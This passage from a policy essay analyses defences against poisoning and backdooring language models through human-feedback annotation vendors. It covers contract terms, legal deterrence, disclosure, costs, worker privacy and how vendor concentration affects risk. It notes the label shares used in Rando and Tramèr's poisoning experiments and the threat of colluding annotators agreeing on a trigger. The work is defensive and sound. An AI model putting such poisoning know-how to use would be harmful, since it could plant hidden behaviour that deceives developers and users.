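| The vendor assigns tasks at random, and nobody judges answers to their own prompts | Single annotators and small groups | Written answers, and staff who control the assignments |
| Different people supply the example answers and the preference labels | Anyone who would poison both stages | Partners who agree on a trigger |
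| The vendor reports any breach within days and helps compare its files with earlier copies | Intruders | Changes made before the first copy |
| Subcontractors accept the same terms, and the developer approves each one | Owners and staff it would otherwise know nothing about | Dishonest people at approved companies |

The first term gives the developer its own evidence, so it doesn't have to trust a certificate. After the Mercor breach, a customer with copies of the labels signed at submission could have checked for alterations without Mercor's help.

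Contracts could also make deliberate falsification an explicit breach, because criminal law may not deter everyone. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but to their knowledge no court has decided whether it covers employees who corrupt a model through authorized access. Much the same uncertainty applies to a contractor who enters false labels through their own account.

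Developers could also publish more about these arrangements, since even Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out its human feedback platforms. A useful disclosure would state the largest share of the data for each training stage that comes from one vendor, whether any vendor supplies more than one stage, and whether the developer can trace each label to an account. This information wouldn't help an attacker much, and it would let outsiders judge whether one person could poison 0.5% or 5% of the labels, the shares used in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

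### What the measures would cost

Some of these terms are cheap to meet, such as signing files automatically or giving a prompt to a different judge. Extra votes and second reviews of written answers cost more because people must be paid to do them. Banerjee and Aarne want research into security measures that slow people down less, so that more companies adopt them.

Stricter identity checks would also create risks for workers, because vendors would keep more of their passports and recorded interviews on file. After a breach like Mercor's, impostors might use those files to pass the checks. A vendor could reduce this risk by deleting the recordings once it has confirmed a worker's identity.

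Monitoring annotators' screens is harder to justify. It could catch someone pasting in answers from a chatbot or using a rented account, but not a saboteur who deliberately picks the worse answer, because an honest annotator who prefers that answer makes the same click. Mercor already faces allegations of such monitoring, which it disputes.

Treating workers better might help somewhat while intruding less on their privacy. Banerjee and Aarne include personal grievances among insiders' motives, and Casper and colleagues attribute some careless labels to payment per example. Paying by the hour would remove the incentive to rush. Neither observation shows that better pay or direct employment prevents sabotage, and better treatment would hardly matter to someone working for a foreign state.

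Strict requirements could also drive small vendors out of business, and Hovde already expects the largest companies to keep extending their lead. Whether having fewer vendors would make poisoning more likely depends partly on whether a backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data, which is disputed. Suppose each vendor has a 2% chance a year of letting in enough poison for a backdoor, independently of the others. If a fixed number is enough, a developer that buys from five vendors has a 9.6% chance of receiving the poison from at least one of them, compared with 2% if it buys from one. If the share matters, spreading the work across vendors helps. A group that controls a tenth of one vendor's labels would control 10% of the developer's data if that vendor were the only supplier, but only 2% if five vendors supplied equal amounts. Rando and Tramèr's attack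 needed 5%.

For the industry as a whole, concentration makes it more likely that every developer's models are poisoned at once. If five developers each have their own vendor, the chance that all five receive poison in the same year is about three in a billion. If they all use the same vendor and its poison reaches every project, the chance is 2%. The average number of models poisoned each year would be the same in both cases, but with a shared vendor, a poisoning would leave no clean model from another developer to check the poisoned ones against.
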